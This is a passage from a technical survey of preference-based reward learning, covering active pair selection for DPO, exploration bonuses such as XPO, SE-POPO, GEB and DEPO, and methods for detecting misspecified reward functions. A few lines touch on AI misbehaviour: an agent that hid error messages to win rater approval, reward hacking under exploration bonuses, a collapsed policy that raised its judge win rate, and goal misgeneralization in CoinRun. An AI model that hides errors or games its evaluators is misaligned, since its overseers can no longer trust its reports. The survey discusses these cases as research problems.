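In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared selected and random pairs in direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It makes each preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. The researchers used four language models with up to 7 billion parameters and collected comparisons from the current policy throughout training.

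Their selection method first picked the prompts for which the policy's responses were least predictable. Among those, it picked the pairs with the largest difference in the reward implied by the policy, which depends on how much more likely each response is under the policy than under the reference policy. The table shows win rates against the starting policy on prompts that test harmlessness, as judged by OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

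| Language model | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.855 | 0.785 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.851 | 0.664 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.685 | 0.651 |

With other judges, the differences were usually small or inconsistent. Selection helped most when training was prone to collapse. When a weak reward model judged Gemma-2B's responses, some runs with random pairs collapsed, and average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 12 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points with selected pairs. Selection also increased the time for each round of collecting comparisons and updating the policy from 9 seconds to 181.

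A win rate can be very misleading. In one of the collapses, the policy's average response length fell from 206 characters to zero over 500 training steps, while its win rate according to the judge rose from 0.5 to above 0.7.

Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, and it doesn't measure disagreement among reward models. A large difference in implied reward may mean that the policy already treats one response as clearly better. Their results are therefore a reason to include random pairs in any comparison, but they don't directly contradict the Google DeepMind results.

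In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested infomax and double Thompson sampling. Thirty open-weight language models each wrote a response to every prompt, and an ensemble of reward models helped choose one pair per prompt for a large language model to judge. The researchers then used each set of comparisons to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO and, separately, a new reward model.

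They also introduced two rules for finding pairs of responses that differ greatly in quality. Double reverse Thompson sampling draws two reward functions and pairs the best response under one with the worst under the other. DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one response has the highest chance of beating the other, using the most favorable estimate the data allow.

| Selection rule | Policy's average gain on four benchmarks | Reward model's gain on RewardBench 2 |
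|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Infomax | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Melikidze and colleagues count a difference as significant if it is at least 0.008 for policies or 0.02 for reward models. By that standard, both infomax and double Thompson sampling produced worse policies than random choice. For reward models, infomax matched random choice and double Thompson sampling did worse. With the two new rules, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons produced better policies than 60,000 randomly chosen ones.

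Double Thompson sampling found good responses, but it often paired two strong ones, and DPO learns little from a pair with almost no difference in quality. Random pairs and double Thompson sampling did much better with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, although they needed large datasets.

### What could reconcile the findings

Part of the conflict probably comes from using comparisons both to learn about the reward function and to train a model with DPO. Comparisons help with learning about the reward function if their answers are uncertain and would provide information about it. But a pair with one clearly better response is a good training example for DPO even if everyone could have predicted the answer.

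One baseline in the study by Melikidze and colleagues illustrates the difference. It always paired a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and assumed that the larger model's response was better. It used no judge, yet it produced the largest gain for the policy, 0.137. Its gain for the reward model, 0.100, was the smallest of any method.

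DPO has to use the same pairs to query the rater and train the policy, but a separate reward model removes this restriction. Asghari and colleagues asked the rater about uncertain pairs, then also trained the policy on the responses with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. This gave the policy the kind of contrast that double reverse Thompson sampling selects for. When they updated the policy without a reward model, the results were only somewhat better than with offline training. In the 2024 experiment, the comparisons trained only the reward model.

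This can't be the whole explanation, because DeltaUCB's large differences in quality also produced the best reward model. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, offer a reason why contrast can help reward models too. Suppose the reward is a single feature, such as clarity, multiplied by an unknown weight. If two responses differ by x in that feature and p is the probability that the first one wins, the information about the weight is:

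information = x²·p·(1 − p)

If the weight is 1, x is also the difference in reward. In this example, the information is 0 when x is 0 and about 0.20 when x is 1. It is highest, at about 0.44, when x is 2.4 and the better response wins about 92% of the time. It falls to 0.09 when x is 6, because the answer is then almost certain in advance. A rule that increases the contrast can therefore help when most pairs are nearly tied and do harm when they are already far apart.

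With several features, the pairs in a batch should also differ from each other. Shen and colleagues score a batch by a determinant, which measures how well its pairs cover the features. If the features are length and politeness, a batch of two pairs scores zero when the responses within each pair differ only in length. It scores above zero when one pair's responses differ in length and the other's differ in politeness.

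In tests of eight selection rules with three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, two versions of the determinant rule gave the most accurate and stable reward models. Rules that chose pairs only by the smallest or the largest predicted difference were less reliable. Smaller batches helped the determinant rule because the program could update the reward model more often between questions. These tests also used a reward model in place of human raters.

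The quality and variety of the available choices also differed. Gleave and Irving chose from 16 existing comparisons at a time, using reward models that were probably too similar. Asghari and colleagues chose from 120 pairs of newly written responses per prompt, and their fixed random networks helped keep the ensemble varied. Their experiment was also much longer, and Dwaracherla and colleagues found signs that the savings grow with the number of comparisons. But the reward models in both Google experiments shared most of their layers, so they may have made some of the same errors.

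The 2026 experiment also used infomax successfully, although infomax did worse than double Thompson sampling in the 2024 experiment. One possible reason is that the policy in the 2026 experiment kept improving, so poor responses became rarer and infomax had fewer chances to waste questions on them. The language model in the 2024 experiment never changed, so it kept producing poor responses.

None of these experiments changed the factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most. It is also uncertain how a better reward model affects the final policy, and Zhao and Jun leave this question open for their own selection rules.

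The value of selection also depends on who answers the questions. In the tests by Oh and colleagues, automated judges answered them, so an extra three minutes of computation per round was hard to justify. If a doctor needs several minutes to compare two pieces of medical advice, the same computation could be worthwhile even if it saved only a few comparisons.

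## Exploration bonuses in online preference training

A rule for selecting pairs can choose only among responses that the policy generates, and the policy may almost never generate the best one. An exploration bonus addresses this by changing the training objective so that the policy generates more responses that nobody has judged. For language models, the bonus is usually an extra term in the direct preference optimization (DPO) loss, which training minimizes.

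### The reward function that a policy implies

DPO has no reward model, but its policy implies one. Standard training maximizes expected reward minus β times the policy's distance from the reference policy. The usual distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the log ratio between the two policies' probabilities. For any reward function r, an exact formula gives the best policy:

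π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π(y) is the policy's probability of writing response y to a given prompt, π_ref(y) is the reference policy's, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives:

r(y) = β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two of them. Every policy therefore determines a candidate reward function, apart from one unknown constant per prompt.

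Suppose β is 1, and training doubles the probability of response A and halves that of response B. A's implied reward is then log 4 ≈ 1.39 higher than B's, and the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that raters choose A 80% of the time. DPO adjusts the policy to make such predictions fit the raters' answers as well as possible. With β = 0.1, predicting the same 80% would require the policy to increase the ratio of A's probability to B's by a factor of about a million. A small β therefore lets the policy move far from its starting point.

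### How optimism becomes a term in the loss

Many candidates may fit the comparisons equally well, and DPO's loss is then the same for all of them. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, choose among them optimistically, by preferring a reward function under which the best achievable result is high. They derive the loss as follows:

1. Measure how badly a reward function r fits the comparisons. Written in terms of the policy, this misfit is the ordinary DPO loss.
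2. Define J*(r) as the highest expected reward, minus the KL penalty, that any policy could achieve if r were right.
3. Choose the r that minimizes misfit(r) − α·J*(r), where α sets the strength of the optimism.
4. Fix the free constant. Adding 10 to every reward raises J* by 10 without changing any predicted answer, so step 3 could raise the constant forever. Cen and colleagues therefore require the rewards to average zero over the responses of a fixed calibration policy, which can be the reference policy.
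5. Write J* in terms of the policy. J*(r) turns out to equal β·log Z, averaged over prompts. By the formula for the implied reward, β·log Z is also r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) for any response. Over the calibration policy's responses r averages zero, which leaves J*(r) = −β · average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

The reference probabilities don't change during training, so the new loss is the DPO loss plus α·β times the average of log π(y) over the calibration policy's responses. Training reduces the extra term by making those familiar responses less likely. Their probability moves to other responses, and the DPO loss still discourages the policy from moving it to ones that raters have rejected.

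For example, suppose the reference policy writes response A 50% of the time, B 49% and C 1%. Raters have found A and B equally good, and nobody has judged C. With β = 1 and the reference policy as the calibration policy, three of the remaining candidates are:

| Reward of C compared with A and B | J* | How often the best policy writes C |
|---|---|---|
| 5 lower | 0.04 | Almost never |
| The same | 0 | 1% |
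| 5 higher | 0.86 | 60% |

All three candidates fit the answers perfectly. Optimism selects the last one, so the policy starts to write C often and raters soon judge it. If C is poor, their answers rule that candidate out. An even higher reward for C would give a higher J*, so the theory also requires a limit on the size of the rewards.

### Exploratory Preference Optimization

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, arrived independently at almost the same term. In each round of their method, XPO, the current policy writes one response, the reference policy writes another, and a rater compares them. XPO then chooses the policy that minimizes:

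α · Σ log π(reference response) − Σ log σ(β·log[π(winner)/π_ref(winner)] − β·log[π(loser)/π_ref(loser)])

Both sums run over all rounds so far, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. The second sum, with its minus sign, is the DPO loss, which is low when the implied rewards make the raters' answers probable. The first sum is the bonus, which lowers the probability of responses that the reference policy wrote. With α = 0, the method is nearly identical to online DPO, which draws both responses from the current policy and relies on random sampling for variety.

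Xie and colleagues prove that online DPO can be far too slow when it relies on chance to explore. They construct a problem with only two possible responses, where the reference policy rarely produces the better one. With a probability that doesn't vanish as β shrinks, online DPO fails to get close to the best policy for at least ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds, which is about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01.

The number of rounds that XPO needs is at most proportional to the following, leaving out logarithmic factors in the number of rounds and a factor for the size of the rewards:

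C · log N / ε²

N is the number of policies under consideration and ε is the allowed shortfall, so halving the shortfall takes about four times as many rounds. C is the coverability, which measures how well the best single mix of responses could cover everything those policies might write. It is at most 2 in the two-response problem, however rarely the reference policy writes the better response. The guarantee assumes that the best policy is among those under consideration and that training finds the true minimum of the loss. The bonus makes that minimum harder to find, and Xie and colleagues expect the difficulty to grow as β falls.

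This result is compatible with Wu and colleagues' proof that a learner with a KL penalty needs no bonus. Their bound contains a factor that grows as the penalty weakens. In this notation the factor is exp(1/β), which is about 300 trillion at β = 0.03, a value used in recent experiments. In their simulations, the method without a bonus did about as well as the optimistic ones. The theoretical case for a bonus is therefore strongest when the penalty is weak and the reference policy seldom produces the best responses.

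### Why near-certain answers teach so little

XPO's guarantee has a weakness of its own. Its bound on the number of rounds contains the factor exp(4R), where R is the range of possible rewards, so each extra point of range multiplies the bound by about 55. Xie and colleagues considered exponential growth of this kind an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model. It comes from converting errors about choices into errors about rewards:

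error in reward ≈ error in choice probability / slope of the Bradley-Terry curve

Where one response is much better than the other, the curve is almost flat, and its slope shrinks exponentially as the difference in reward grows.

Suppose we want to know whether a new response is worth 10 or 8, and we compare it with a weak response worth 0. Raters choose the new response 99.995% of the time if it is worth 10 and 99.97% if it is worth 8, so telling the two cases apart would take thousands of answers. If we compare it with a response worth 8 instead, raters choose the new response 88% of the time if it is worth 10 and 50% if it is worth 8. When the two values are equally likely at the start, one answer gives about 0.00009 bits of information in the comparison with the weak response and about 0.13 bits in the other, about 1,400 times as much.

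XPO makes the first kind of comparison more and more often as it improves, because its second response always comes from the reference policy. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(Rmax) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, avoid this by replacing the opponent as the policy gets better. Their method, SE-POPO, repeats an inner procedure called POPO:

1. The reference policy serves as the first opponent.
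2. For a fixed number of rounds, raters compare the current policy's responses with the opponent's. The loss includes a bonus for a high predicted chance of beating the opponent, where earlier methods used a bonus for high predicted reward.
3. The resulting policy becomes the next opponent, and step 2 starts again.

Even against a weak opponent, POPO finds a policy that is better by at least a fixed amount of reward, so about R repetitions are enough to produce a strong opponent. Once the policy's responses are at most 1 point better than the opponent's, the curve is no longer flat, and Chen and colleagues prove that the remaining shortfall in reward is at most 20·R times the shortfall in the chance of winning. For a problem with d features, the total number of comparisons is at most proportional to d·R⁷/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. Increasing R from 10 to 11 roughly doubles this bound.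 The main proof assumes that choice probabilities are a weighted sum of known features, and an extension relaxes this assumption.

A small experiment using DPO without a bonus supports the reasoning about opponents. After three rounds of training, the policy beat the original model 91.2% of the time when both training responses came from the current policy, and 89.4% when one came from the reference policy. The gap in average reward was larger. However, Xie and colleagues warn that, in theory, drawing both responses from the current policy can lead to poor exploration. SE-POPO compromises by holding the opponent fixed during each repetition.

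SE-POPO's full bonus requires the policy to generate new responses during every update, which was too slow. Chen and colleagues kept only the part that lowers the probability of the opponent's responses, so the term they used is close to XPO's. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, using a reward model as the rater. When the same reward model judged responses to held-out prompts, SE-POPO beat the original model 73.3% of the time, compared with 73.0% for XPO and 72.4% for DPO. The differences were larger on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a separate GPT-4-class judge and corrects for length. SE-POPO scored 40.1, XPO 38.2 and DPO 36.1. On nine academic tests of knowledge and reasoning, SE-POPO was best on four, DPO on three and XPO on two.

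Both bonuses also made responses about 4% longer than DPO did. Lowering the log-probability of existing responses favors longer responses, because every additional word lowers a response's probability. Raters who like long answers would reinforce this, so some of the apparent exploration may be padding.

### When a bonus pulls the policy back

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) argues that the usual theory behind these bonuses does not produce optimism. It analyzes the bonus J*(r) without the calibration in step 4. Under the KL penalty, J* is then the free constant β·log Z. Training can raise this constant without changing the policy, so the bonus has no effect.

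With other measures of distance from the reference policy, the effect can be harmful. Forward KL, for example, averages the log ratio over the reference policy's responses instead of the current policy's. The bonus then becomes the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over those responses, which is highest when the two policies are identical, so it pulls the policy back toward the reference policy. This is XPO's term with the opposite sign. Li and colleagues prove similar results for a wide family of distances.

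Li and colleagues' General Exploratory Bonus (GEB) fixes this problem by adjusting the reward inside J* according to how likely the reference policy is to generate each response. With this adjustment, the bonus more strongly encourages responses that the reference policy rarely generates. The table shows the simplest version of GEB, in which training aims to increase the average of each quantity over the reference policy's responses.

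| Distance from the reference policy | Uncorrected bonus | Simplest GEB bonus |
|---|---|---|
| KL, the usual choice | Constant | −π(y) |
| Forward KL | log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) | log(1 − π(y)) |
| Hellinger distance | √(π(y)/π_ref(y)) | √(1.5 − π(y)) |

The GEB terms all increase as the policy generates the reference policy's responses less often. Li and colleagues apply them only to responses that raters rejected, so that training keeps raising the probability of preferred ones.

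The criticism applies more to the general theory than to the methods people use. Cen and colleagues fix the constant before they add the bonus, and Li and colleagues show that the terms in XPO, SE-POPO and Cen and colleagues' method are special cases of GEB. In practice, GEB's advantage is mainly that it also works with other distances. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) achieves this more directly by adding a confidence bonus to the estimated reward of each response and then computing the best policy for the total.

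Li and colleagues tested GEB on Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, again with a reward model as the rater. The table shows win rates against the original models under the KL penalty.

| Training method | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| Uncorrected bonus | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| Method of Cen and colleagues | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
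| GEB, three versions | 79.7–81.0% | 74.3–75.0% |

The uncorrected bonus gave the same results as DPO, as the theory predicts. With Hellinger distance, it did worse than DPO on both models, by 1.2 and 2.9 percentage points. With forward KL, it did worse on Mistral but slightly better on Llama 3. XPO helped one model and hurt the other, so its advantage over DPO in Chen and colleagues' experiments may not be reliable. GEB's policies produced more responses that were unlikely under the reference policy, but a standard measure of variety in wording barely changed.

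GEB uses rarity under the reference policy in place of uncertainty about the reward, and the two can differ. A response may be rare because it is nonsense, or may remain rare after raters have judged it many times. In this respect GEB is closer to the novelty bonuses of ordinary reinforcement learning than to methods that track which candidate reward functions remain plausible.

### A bonus based on past comparisons

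Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, base the bonus on what raters have already compared. Their method, DEPO, describes each response by 512 numbers computed from a frozen language model's internal activity, and describes a pair by the difference ψ between its two responses. It then calculates a margin of error:

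margin = γ·√(ψᵀ·V⁻¹·ψ)

V is a matrix that accumulates the differences in all earlier pairs, and γ scales the margin. Suppose there are only two features, length and formality, and 99 earlier pairs each differed by 1 in length and not at all in formality. If each feature starts at 1, V holds 100 for length and 1 for formality. A new pair that differs by 1 in length gets a margin of 0.1·γ, while one that differs by 1 in formality gets 1·γ. DEPO adds the margin to the implied difference in reward when it calculates the chance that the policy's response wins, which raises that chance more for pairs that differ in unfamiliar ways.

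The guarantee improves when the comparisons cover the features well, but it again worsens exponentially with the size of the rewards. Zhang and colleagues repeated Chen and colleagues' setup. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. In each comparison, the program that passed more tests won.

| Training method | Win rate on held-out prompts | AlpacaEval 2 | LiveCodeBench, medium problems solved |
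|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.5% | 36.1 | 14.5% |
| XPO | 72.9% | 38.2 | 15.2% |
| POPO | 73.2% | 40.1 | 15.0% |
| DEPO | 74.1% | 41.6 | 18.8% |

The reported error ranges for the first two columns are ±0.5 to ±0.7, so the differences between neighboring methods are often close to the noise. DPO solved 57.6% of easy programming problems and 8.7% of hard ones, while DEPO solved 62.5% and 9.7%. DEPO's results also depended on the weight of the bonus. Doubling the weight reduced the win rate on held-out prompts from 74.1% to 72.4%, and cutting it to a tenth reduced the win rate to 72.2%, both slightly below DPO.

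DEPO's comparisons covered more varied contrasts than the other methods' did, but it isn't clear that the margin caused the gains. The typical margin is only about 0.02 in the simplified loss that Zhang and colleagues used for training. Shifting the logistic curve by that much changes its slope, and therefore how strongly the bonus pushes the policy, by at most 2%. As published, the simplified loss also raises the probability of the second response in each pair, while XPO and SE-POPO lower it.

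All these experiments gave each method the same number of training rounds and compared the final scores. They show small improvements for a given amount of feedback, but they don't measure how many answers a bonus would save. None of the main comparisons used human raters.

### When to use a bonus and when to use a penalty

An exploration bonus pays the policy for going where the reward estimate may be wrong, and that is also where reward hacking happens. The cautious methods described earlier use the same uncertainty to lower a response's reward. Hahami and colleagues show that the two approaches are versions of one formula. Their cautious reward has an optimistic counterpart:

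optimistic reward = β · log(average of exp(r/β))

When candidate rewards are normally distributed, the optimistic reward is the mean plus the variance divided by 2β, and the cautious reward is the mean minus that amount. Suppose one response has a known reward of 1, and another has a mean reward of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5. With β = 0.5, the uncertain response has an optimistic reward of 1.05, which makes it the better choice, and a cautious reward of 0.55.

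Hahami and colleagues derive the optimistic version for a learner that treats its probabilities as correct and ignores robustness, and the cautious version for one that needs protection against reward hacking. Their analysis, unlike Cen and colleagues', has no later rounds of feedback. Cen and colleagues use the bonus −α·J*(r) when new comparisons will arrive and reverse its sign when the data are fixed. The reversed term raises the probability of the calibration policy's responses, which keeps the trained policy close to familiar text. Cen and colleagues prove that using it amounts to maximizing the worst-case result over reward functions that fit the data reasonably well. On multiple-choice science questions with a fixed set of comparisons, their cautious version performed well with three language models and avoided the overoptimization that harmed the baselines.

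A bonus is therefore appropriate when people will judge the uncertain responses before anyone relies on them. If the reward estimate for response C was too high, the next comparisons correct it. New comparisons in every round similarly prevented collapse in the experiments of Wolf and colleagues. With a fixed dataset, the mistake would remain and the policy would keep producing C.

New feedback helps only if raters can recognize the mistake. In the software-installation example, where the agent hid error messages, raters would have approved of the bad behavior each time they saw the log, so a bonus that led the agent to try it would have made matters worse. The correction also has to come before any harm, which is easy when a language model drafts text for a rater but not when an agent sends emails or deletes files.

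DEPO returns the policy from its final update, which still includes the exploration bonus, so even good raters have no later round in which to correct the bonus's effects. The argument for replacing the bonus with a penalty on fixed data also seems to apply here. The released policy could be trained separately on all the collected comparisons, with a penalty for uncertainty, and the optimistic policy used only to find responses worth showing to raters.

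## Proposing reward functions that were not among the candidates

Most of the methods so far narrow down a set of candidate reward functions but can't add to it. If none of the candidates is right, more answers can make the learner confident in a wrong one.

Suppose the delivery robot's owner has a baby who sleeps beside the path, so the owner cares only about quiet. The robot has two candidate reward functions, one that rewards speed and one that rewards an unmarked lawn, and neither depends on noise. The lawn route is quick and quiet, so the owner always picks it over the path. The lawn route scores 1 point higher than the path under the speed candidate and 1 point lower under the lawn-care candidate.

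| Number of answers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the speed candidate | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Probability of the lawn-care candidate | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

After five answers, the robot is 99% sure the owner wants speed. If a faster route opens under the baby's window, the robot will take it.

Sometimes the answers fit none of the candidates, and updating by Bayes' rule doesn't reveal this. Suppose the robot asks the owner to choose between two new routes, one of which is quicker and easier on the lawn but noisier. Both candidates rate that route 2 points higher, so under each of them the owner should choose it 88% of the time. The owner picks the other route three times in a row. Those answers have a probability of about 0.002 under each candidate, but the update depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so the robot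 is still 99% sure about speed.

### Noticing that no candidate fits

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, keep the information that this update throws away. Their robot estimates a second unknown, β, which measures how closely the person's behavior follows a candidate. For comparisons, the idea would look like this:

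P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(r(A) − r(B))))

At β = 0, the candidate has no effect on the predicted answers, and each answer has a probability of 0.5. The owner's three surprising answers have a probability of 0.125 at β = 0 and about 0.0017 at β = 1, so they are about 74 times as likely at β = 0. If the most probable β is close to zero for every candidate, the robot can stop and ask for help, or ignore the feedback.

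Bobu and colleagues tested this with demonstrations. Twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's candidates combined efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When people tried to protect the laptop, the robot inferred the right candidate with a high β from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep the coffee away from their own bodies, which none of the candidates included, the robot spread its probability over all the candidates at the lowest values of β.

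The check fails when a wrong candidate happens to explain the behavior. For example, the speed candidate gives the owner's first five answers a probability of 0.21, compared with 0.03 for coin tosses. This also happened with real people. From a different starting position, some motions that kept the cup away from the person also kept it away from the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered.

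In a second study, 12 people corrected the arm's behavior by pushing it while it moved. One task was to straighten a tilted cup, but the robot's reward function had no feature for tilt. A standard method treated the pushes as corrections to the cup's height above the table and adjusted that instead. Bobu and colleagues' method gave the pushes little weight and ended up significantly closer to the intended behavior. The robot still didn't learn to hold the cup upright, because a low β shows that a feature is missing but not which one. When the robot did have the relevant feature, the two methods did about equally well.

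### Trees that grow new distinctions

Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, use people's answers to create new distinctions between situations. Their reward function is a tree of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the distance to the goal is at least 1.16. The tests sort every moment of behavior into regions, and each region has its own reward. The tree starts as a single region with a reward of 0 and grows as follows:

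1. People compare pairs of trajectories, and the program turns their answers into a score for each trajectory.
2. It divides each score evenly over the trajectory's steps. A region's reward is the average over all the steps that fall in it.
3. It tries splitting each region at every value of every measured quantity, and keeps the split that most reduces the squared error. It repeats this until the tree reaches a maximum size.
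4. It then removes splits one at a time and keeps the size with the best fit to the answers, after a penalty for each region.
5. It chooses new pairs, favoring trajectories with high or uncertain scores, and returns to step 1.

For example, suppose one drive of ten steps scores 10 and another scores −10, which is 1 and −1 per step. The first drive spends eight steps on the path and two on the lawn, and the second does the reverse. Treating the path and lawn as a single region gives a reward of 0 and a squared error of 20. Splitting them gives rewards of 0.6 for the path and −0.6 for the lawn, and reduces the error to 12.8.

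Bewley and Lecue used 600 to 620 comparisons per task, which takes a person about an hour. When a program made the comparisons using the true reward, agents trained on the learned rewards matched or nearly matched one trained directly on the true reward in all four tasks. When 62 people made the comparisons instead, the agents did this when balancing a pendulum and landing a spacecraft, but not in a maze or when driving a car to a goal.

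The tree revealed the problem with the car, which was penalized for leaving a narrow corridor straight ahead and rewarded for facing away from the goal. The car always started facing right, and in most of the successful recordings it drove straight to a goal on that side. Dividing the score evenly over all the steps had therefore rewarded staying in the corridor as well as reaching the goal.

Stopping the questions too early caused another failure. In the landing task, one person's answers during the first 100 attempts produced a tree that rewarded being near the ground at any speed, so the agent crashed. When Bewley and Lecue spread the same number of questions over more of the training, the tree gained a test for descending too fast, and the landings became soft. The tree could add this test because the program already recorded vertical speed, and a tree can set new thresholds only on recorded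 quantities.

### Reward functions written as code

A language model can write a reward function as a short program, using any variable in the simulator. *Eureka* (2023) searches over such programs in rounds. In each round, the language model writes 16 programs, and a standard algorithm trains an agent on each. The language model then revises the program whose agent scored best on the task. In the basic version, the experimenter has to define this score in advance.

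In a version with human feedback, a person writes comments instead. In one example, the language model's first program for a running humanoid rewarded forward speed and penalized wasted energy, strained joints and falling. The person asked for something that looked more like running, and the model revised the program.

Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *ICPL*, replace the score with people's choices:

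1. The language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, and writes six reward functions that run without errors.
2. A standard algorithm trains one agent on each.
3. A person watches a video of each agent and picks the best and the worst.
4. The language model receives both reward functions, a record of how their parts changed during training, and the differences between successive winners. It then writes six more.
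5. After five rounds, the person picks the best of the five winners.

Picking the best of six videos takes five comparisons and picking the worst of the rest takes four, so each round takes nine. Five rounds plus four comparisons for the final choice make 5·9 + 4 = 49 comparisons. The table shows scores on four robot tasks, where higher is better. PEBBLE is the earlier method that fits a neural-network reward model.

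| Task | PEBBLE, 15,000 comparisons | Reward code without feedback | ICPL, simulated choices | ICPL, real people | Eureka, true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | 8.5 | 9.4 | 12.0 | 11.1 | 10.9 |
| Humanoid | 6.2 | 8.3 | 9.2 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| Shadow robot hand | 0.2 | 9.5 | 13.2 | 10.7 | 11.5 |
| Allegro robot hand | 0.3 | 23.9 | 25.0 | 24.1 | 25.3 |

Yu and colleagues estimate that their method needs at least 30 times fewer human answers than earlier methods. But the language model's reward code beat PEBBLE on all four tasks without any feedback, so most of the saving comes from what the model had already learned about such tasks. The comparisons add a smaller improvement, which was sometimes tiny with real people. Each figure is the best of five experiments, and results varied a lot between runs.

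In one test, a humanoid had to jump like a person, a task with no known reward function. It usually lifted one leg and pushed off with the other. In the first round, a volunteer passed over an agent that got off the ground this way and chose one that tried to use both legs but never left the ground. A few rounds later, the humanoid bent both legs and jumped. Of 20 other people, 17 preferred this jump to the best one from 180 reward functions written without feedback. The volunteer's choices therefore helped shape new reward functions as well as select among existing ones.

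### Features that agree during training

Concept extrapolation looks for different reward functions that explain the training data equally well. The standard example is CoinRun, a video game where the player runs past obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end. When the coin was somewhere else, the agents tended to run past it to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go to the right" had earned the same reward throughout training, and ordinary training did not reveal that both were possible reward functions.

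Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, have a program find both:

1. The agent trains on ordinary levels, and the program keeps examples of images that did and did not earn the reward.
2. The agent explores 50 levels with the coin in other places, without seeing any rewards.
3. The program looks for two reward functions that both fit the original examples but disagree about the new images.
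4. A person sees an image that scores highly under each function and chooses the one that shows success.
5. The agent trains on the new levels for another 100,000 steps, using the chosen function as its reward.

The researchers then tested each agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right, sometimes jumping | 55.5% |
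| Standard training | 59.1% |
| Maximizes the average of the two functions, with no human choice | 65.4% |
| Maximizes the function that the person chose | 71.7% |

The person's single choice added about 6 percentage points, the difference between the last two rows. Some of the remaining gain over standard training may come from extra practice on the new levels. The search algorithm is proprietary, so other researchers can't easily check how it finds the two functions. Armstrong and colleagues mention a published relative, DivDis, which trains one model with several outputs and penalizes them for sharing information about unlabeled data.

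A designer who notices the problem in advance can use a simpler remedy. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the training levels was enough for agents to find coins anywhere in a level. Concept extrapolation is more useful when nobody has thought of the second explanation.

### Searching over written criteria

Since 2025, many researchers have used language models to propose criteria in ordinary language, such as "the image shows the right number of objects." A second model, the judge, scores each response or image against the criteria. The criteria and their weights form a reward function that people can read.

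Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, do this for image generation. They start with 256 pairs of images for which people have already chosen the better one, and repeat these steps:

1. A model looks at each pair, explains why people might have preferred the winner, and turns the explanation into general criteria.
2. The judge gives each image a score from 0 to 1 for each criterion, equal to its probability of answering "yes."
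3. The program fits a weight for each criterion so that the weighted totals predict people's choices. A penalty on the size of the weights sets many of them to zero, which removes the redundant criteria. The program also drops any criterion with a negative weight.
4. It finds pairs that the current criteria rank wrongly, and the model proposes new criteria to explain what they miss.

Suppose image A scores 0.9 for the right number of objects and 0.4 for sharpness, while image B scores 0.3 and 0.8. With weights of 3 and 1, the difference in reward is 3·0.6 − 1·0.4 = 1.4, so the predicted chance that people prefer A is 80%.

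With an 8-billion-parameter judge, the learned criteria predicted 62.5% of the choices in a benchmark of unfamiliar image comparisons. When comparing the images directly, the same judge scored 59.4%, as did HPSv3, a reward model trained on a large set of human preferences. On comparisons like those in its training data, however, HPSv3 scored 74.0% and the criteria scored 63.9%. With Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger judge, the criteria's advantage over direct comparison was at most 0.6 percentage points.

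Wrongly ranked pairs were useful for finding new criteria. In one set of tests, revising the criteria using these pairs raised accuracy from 60.1% to 61.3%, compared with 60.3% when using random pairs.

Training an image generator on the criteria also worked better than training it on HPSv3's scores. Given a prompt for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball, the generator trained on HPSv3 added a person, and HPSv3 still gave the image a high score. In a test with 30 people and 20 prompts, participants chose among images from four generators. They picked the image from the generator trained on the criteria 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. But Kao and colleagues selected their 256 pairs with the help of an existing reward model, so the method relies on more human data than those pairs.

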